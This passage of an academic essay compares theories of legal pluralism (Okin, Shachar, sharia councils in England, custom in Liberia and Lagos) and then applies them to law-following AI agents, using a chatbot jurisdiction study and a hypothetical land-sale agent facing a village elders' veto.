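The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin gave the best-known warning against deferring to groups in her essay *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997). She argued that defenders of group rights focus on differences between groups and pay too little attention to differences of power within them. She also argued that they neglect the home, where much of most cultures is practiced and passed on. Rules about marriage, divorce, children and inheritance affect women's lives more than men's, and in many traditions their purpose has been to let men control women. When a state hands family law to a group, it tends to strengthen the older men who already speak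 for the group. Okin concluded that no one should settle a group's rights without hearing from its women, especially its younger women.

The evidence from England supports her on the main point. Men can divorce by declaration while women have to apply, and only women had to buy their way out of a marriage. The evidence from Liberia also supports her, and it isn't limited to women. The workshops made people with connections more secure and people without them less secure, and the rise in crime reports came from people whom custom had disadvantaged.

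But the review also shows why her warning does not by itself justify refusing all deference. Most users of sharia councils are the women she wanted to protect, and they go there to get out of a marriage. If the councils closed, a religious woman whose husband refused to pronounce *talaq* would have few other ways to be free in her own eyes and her community's. Non-state law also does not always favour men. The custom that the High Court of Lagos upheld in 1961 gave a daughter's branch of the family more than an equal division among the children would have. And English law itself is unjust to a wife whose marriage is unregistered, because it gives her no share of her husband's property as his wife.

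Okin's demand that women take part is easier to defend than a general suspicion of custom. Courts can also act on it, as South Africa's judges did in *Mayelane* when they did not rely on traditional leaders alone. Few sharia councils in England had women on their panels, which would be a reason to give less weight to their accounts of what Islamic law requires.

### Shachar's division of jurisdiction

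Ayelet Shachar, a legal scholar who shared Okin's worry, looked for a way to protect women without making them choose between their rights and their culture. In *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001), she proposed that the state and the group divide authority over the same dispute. A divorce has at least two parts. One is status, meaning whether the marriage has ended and the spouses can remarry. The other is distribution, meaning who gets the house, who pays support and where the children live. Under Shachar's scheme, the religious body could decide one and the state the other, but neither could control both.

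Members would also have the right to move a matter to the other authority at certain points if the first failed to give them a remedy. Shachar expected this to change the group from within, because a tribunal that loses members to the civil courts whenever it treats women badly has a reason to treat them better. Berman's procedures for managing conflicts between legal orders also leave more than one authority in place, but they are meant mainly for institutions, whereas Shachar starts from the individual member's choice.

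Ontario's old arbitration law failed her test because a single religious arbitrator could also settle property and support. England formally comes close to passing, because councils decide religious status while civil courts divide property and make decisions about children. The panel's proposed code would have made this division of authority explicit.

In practice, decisions about status overlap with decisions about money and children. A wife who gives back her *mahr* to get a *khula* makes a financial settlement as part of a decision about status. Councils told the panel that they did not decide about money or children, but that they would help a couple reach agreement on those subjects if asked. The dissenting member called it "naïve and unrealistic" to suppose that councils deal only with the religious marriage. Shachar's scheme would need to let a civil court undo concessions that a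 wife made under pressure, and the wife would need to know that she could ask the court to do so.

The division also depends on the state handling distribution. A woman with no registered marriage can obtain her religious status from a council, but she has no claim in the civil courts to the distribution that should follow, so the right to move the dispute there is worth very little to her. Compulsory registration would do more to give women like her the choice Shachar proposes than any change in the councils, though it would also override the decision of couples who have deliberately avoided legal marriage.

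Evidence from Liberia supports half of her argument. People whom custom disadvantages use another forum when they have one, and legal aid improved the results for those who got it. There is less evidence for the other half, since neither the survey nor the police experiment measured whether elders began to treat minorities or women better because they feared losing cases to the state. Competition could even have the opposite effect if dissatisfied people leave and the elders go on judging only those who are satisfied with them.

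### Whether refusing recognition hides the tribunals

The panel argued against a ban on sharia councils on practical grounds. People can set up a council anywhere, and it needs only the respect of those who use it. Demand for religious divorce would continue after a ban, so councils might go "underground", where discrimination and high fees would be harder to detect. Women might also travel abroad for a divorce and put themselves at risk there. The panel pointed out that those who favoured a ban had offered no other way to get a religious divorce.

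This argument is persuasive against a ban, although it is a prediction and the panel had no ban to study. Witch hunts in Liberia show at least that communities may continue a practice after the state forbids it. People sometimes also use the argument against merely refusing recognition, where it is much weaker. English law has never recognised sharia councils as courts, but they have worked openly since the 1980s, some as registered charities. When Ontario stopped enforcing religious arbitration awards in 2006, it took away a legal benefit but punished nobody for giving religious advice. Without a count of arbitrations before and after, no one can say whether more of them were held in secret.

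The state already had incomplete information about the councils in England. A government-backed panel could not determine their number to within fifty, and it never saw one reach a decision. Regulation might have improved this, but it would also have given the councils the official approval that the dissenting member feared. The other safeguards the panel discussed, such as registered marriages, legal aid and judges who can delay a civil decree, do not require the state to decide whether the councils apply law.

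## Which law AI systems are asked to follow

Lawyers and computer scientists who want AI systems to obey the law have to decide which rules they mean by "law". Their proposals mainly concern AI agents, systems that carry out computer tasks, such as buying goods or filing documents, with little supervision. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that an agent should be loyal to the person it works for but refuse to break the law for them. They want the law to impose duties directly on agents without making them legal persons. They think the case for this is strongest where agents do the work of government officials, because immunity rules often prevent people from suing officials or the state after the law is broken.

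### What these writers mean by law

O'Keefe and colleagues do not ask AI agents to obey every law, and they say they are uncertain which laws to include. They consider the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, the most important. All of these are state law. The discussion of *Law-Following AI 1*, from the series of online posts in which O'Keefe first set out the idea, contains a wider definition: compliance with "some defined set of human-originating rules". That could include the village elders' veto or the credit association's code, if whoever defined the set included them. It fits religious law less well, since many believers hold that their law does not originate with humans.

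The main alternative to having AI systems follow the law is to give them moral principles. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) gives four reasons for preferring law. Democratically enacted laws are more legitimate than moral principles that no one voted for. Law comes from a small number of authoritative sources, "such as constitutions, statutes, and case law". Legal prohibitions are usually clearer than moral ones, and law has established ways to settle disagreements about its meaning.

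Only the first of these reasons, legitimacy, favours state law over other written rules. The New York diamond dealers' club also has an authoritative rulebook and arbitrators who settle disputes. Unwritten custom does worse on these points, as the Lagos court found when it had to learn the rule of *igikankan* from a single witness. But the argument from legitimacy covers only laws that voters had some say in. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) accept this limit in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, claiming legitimacy for law "at least in democratic societies". They add that law can be legitimate because people accept its content. By that standard, a custom accepted by a whole village might be more legitimate than a statute few of the villagers have read.

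Kolt and colleagues describe law as a "lower bound" on how AI systems should behave. Law leaves many moral questions open and contains only a small part of what a community values, so a system that obeys it may still act badly. But they also say that an AI system should not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination, and they suggest international human rights as a possible standard where national law violates those rights. The term "lower bound" doesn't fit these exceptions well, because a system should not meet the legal standard in those cases. It fits the elders' veto better, because an agent that complies with the land statute could still have reasons to respect the elders.

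Kolt and colleagues list agency, tort, property, criminal, constitutional and international law as options for AI systems, but not custom or religious law. Private rules are included mainly through contracts. In *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026), a start-up's AI agent collects data from websites, and Kolt asks whether it complied with the sites' terms of service, which he treats as a question about compliance with law. A company wrote those terms, but they bind visitors, if at all, because state law enforces contracts. The credit association's code could bind a member in the same way, which would be weak legal pluralism.

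### What developers tell their systems

AI companies already write documents describing how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. According to Kolt and colleagues, the 2025 Model Spec requires models to comply with applicable laws and ranks rules in a "chain of command". Anthropic's 2023 constitution included principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and on Apple's terms of service, but gave little guidance on resolving conflicts between its principles. The 2026 revision does not incorporate such texts and is meant to give better guidance on conflicts. Kolt and colleagues object that companies write these documents with too little public input, and want outsiders to be able to examine the versions in use.

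Whether an instruction to obey "applicable" law covers custom depends on the country. It would cover custom in Papua New Guinea, because the constitution makes custom part of the country's law, but not in a country whose statutes ignore custom.

Organisations that use a model can also give it standing instructions, known as a system prompt. If the credit association used an AI agent to process loans, it could put its code in the system prompt, and the agent would turn down a borrower with only one supporter, whether or not the code is law. The elders cannot give such instructions to an agent that someone else has set up. An AI system may therefore follow the rules of a firm or an association more reliably than the elders' custom.

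### Choosing a jurisdiction

Kolt and colleagues offer several ways to choose which country's or region's law an AI system should follow. The system could follow the law of the place where it operates, where its servers are, where its developer, deployer or user is, or where the people affected by its actions live. They also ask whether legislators, courts, developers or users should make this choice. A system might work out the jurisdiction from location data, information about the user or a clause in a contract.

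In the village land sale, these options could point to three or four countries. The developer might be in California, the servers in Ireland and everyone affected in the village. Choosing a law for land ownership is usually easy, because courts in most countries apply the law of the place where the land is. The choice would be harder for an online loan or a dispute about personal data.

All of these options select a territory, but personal laws like India's vary by religious community, which an AI system cannot determine from location data. The system would have to ask about religion, and then deal with converts and mixed families. This difficulty arises within state law, so even someone who rejects strong pluralism has to face it.

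### Which country chatbots assume

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested how chatbots respond to prompts about public rules and services that don't mention a country. They wrote 60 short prompts, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", and gave each one in English and in Mandarin Chinese to seven models, four from American developers and three from Chinese ones.

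The instructions also varied. The models received either no added instructions, an instruction to be helpful, direct and concise, or an instruction to give only one answer. The experiment produced 2,520 responses. A bilingual annotator, who did not know which model had written each response, recorded which country or region's rules it assumed. A second person independently labelled 150 of the responses and agreed with the first on 83.3% of them.

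The table shows how often the models assumed American or Chinese rules in two of the three conditions. Most of the other answers compared several countries or stayed general, and some assumed the rules of another country.

| Instruction | Models' origin | Language | American rules | Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | United States | English | 29.2% | 0.4% |
| None added | United States | Chinese | 0.8% | 42.9% |
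| None added | China | English | 16.1% | 7.8% |
| None added | China | Chinese | 1.1% | 61.7% |
| Give only one answer | United States | English | 69.6% | 0.8% |
| Give only one answer | United States | Chinese | 0.0% | 58.8% |
| Give only one answer | China | English | 81.1% | 0.6% |
| Give only one answer | China | Chinese | 5.6% | 46.1% |

The language of the question mattered much more than where the developer was based. Under all three conditions, all seven models assumed Chinese rules more often when the prompt was in Chinese and American rules more often when it was in English. Someone in Toronto who asks about unemployment insurance in Chinese may therefore get a fluent answer about the wrong country. Wang and Suresh recommend that chatbots ask where the user is, or at least state which country the answer applies to.

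The study cannot show why this happens. The cause could be the training data, the wording of the translations or hidden instructions from the companies that run the models. The prompts were bare phrases, whereas people in real conversations often mention where they live. Wang and Suresh did not study whether anyone acted on a wrong answer, and their results for English and Chinese may not hold for other languages.

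The study also can't show whether chatbots overlook custom or religious law. Its labels record only countries and regions, and none of the 60 prompts is about land ownership, marriage or inheritance, which custom and religious law often govern. A chatbot that followed the recommendation and asked the farmer which country he lived in would find the right land statute, but its answer might still not take the elders into account.

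### An AI agent and the elders' veto

Suppose the neighbour in the invented land sale asks an AI agent to register the deed online without the elders' consent. What each theory implies for this case must be inferred, because the theorists of legal pluralism did not have AI agents in mind and the writers on law-following AI did not discuss this sale.

If "law" means only state law, whether the agent may file the deed depends on the statute. If the statute doesn't recognize custom, the farmer is free to sell, and the agent may file the deed and ignore the sister's share under religious law. If the statute requires the elders' consent, the agent must refuse to file until they give it. The same instruction to obey state law could therefore lead to opposite results in two villages with identical customs on opposite sides of a border.

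Where courts recognise custom, the agent also has to find out what the custom is. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having agents predict how a court would decide, without relying on bribed judges or hidden evidence. In a country with Nigeria's rules, the agent would have to predict whether a judge would find the veto proved and not repugnant. It would base this prediction on recorded cases, and therefore on official customary law, even if the village had since changed its practice. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that one judge's ruling could change the behaviour of every law-following agent at once. A mistaken or outdated ruling on custom could then immediately govern thousands of land sales.

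If strong pluralism is right, the elders' veto may be law even where the statute ignores it. Griffiths meant strong pluralism as a description, so it does not tell the agent which law to obey. In this case the agent could obey both, because the statute permits the sale without requiring it, and waiting for the elders would break neither law.

An AI agent that obeys both state and non-state law must always follow the more restrictive one. Suppose a widow asks an agent to register land that a statute gives her but custom denies her. If the agent refuses, it complies with custom and probably breaks no statute, since the statute does not oblige a private agent to help her, but she loses the practical benefit of her right. An agent that obeyed every legal order would give elders and religious authorities a veto over what state law permits.

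If the statute requires the land registry to accept every valid deed, an agent working for the registry could not wait for the elders without breaking state law. O'Keefe and colleagues' argument is strongest here, because people need to know that officials, human or not, will apply the published rules. A registry that enforced unrecognised customs on its own initiative would be using a power that no one had given it.

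Tamanaha's test would probably count the elders' custom and the religious rules as law, but not the association's code. To apply it, the agent has to find out what the villagers regard as law. An AI model trained mostly on written texts may reproduce what officials and scholars have said about the village more accurately than what the villagers say. Even if the agent had perfect information, the test would not determine what the agent should do. Tamanaha leaves that choice to judges and the rules of their own legal system, and a private AI agent is not a judge.

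### Treating the veto as a fact

The agent can take the elders' veto into account without obeying it or deciding whether it is law. It can treat the veto as a fact about what people in the village expect and how they are likely to react. Before filing the deed, it could tell the neighbour that the elders normally have to agree to such a sale, that the farmer's relatives may refuse to accept it, and that the sister may claim a share. It could then ask whether he wants to go ahead.

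Kolt and colleagues do not discuss elders, but some of their points support this approach. They note that agency law, which governs people who act for others, sometimes requires an agent to ask for clarification. They also warn that a system could follow the letter of the law and still do harm by ignoring "background norms, practices, and conventions". In their example, a self-driving car that always kept to the speed limit would disrupt accepted practices such as speeding in a medical emergency. The New York dress trade is a harder case, because a payroll agent that enforced the union contract to the letter would have ruined the contractors Moore described, but one that followed the trade's customs would have helped to break a binding contract.

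If the neighbour learns from the agent that the elders will object, he may tell it to file the deed tonight, before they hear of the sale. An agent that treated the veto only as a fact would have no reason of its own to refuse. The warning protects the buyer from a surprise, but it does not help the sister, who is not the agent's client and may not know that her brother is selling.

To protect her, the agent would need information about her interests and a reason to care about them. Legal status alone does not give an agent, a judge or a neighbour that reason. The reason could be that she has long relied on receiving her share, or that her brother is selling something she reasonably believes is partly hers. A developer could instruct an agent to notify people in her position, or to refuse to help conceal a sale from them, without first deciding whether religious law is law. But the instruction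 would limit the agent's loyalty to its client where state law did not, so the developer would have to defend it on moral grounds.
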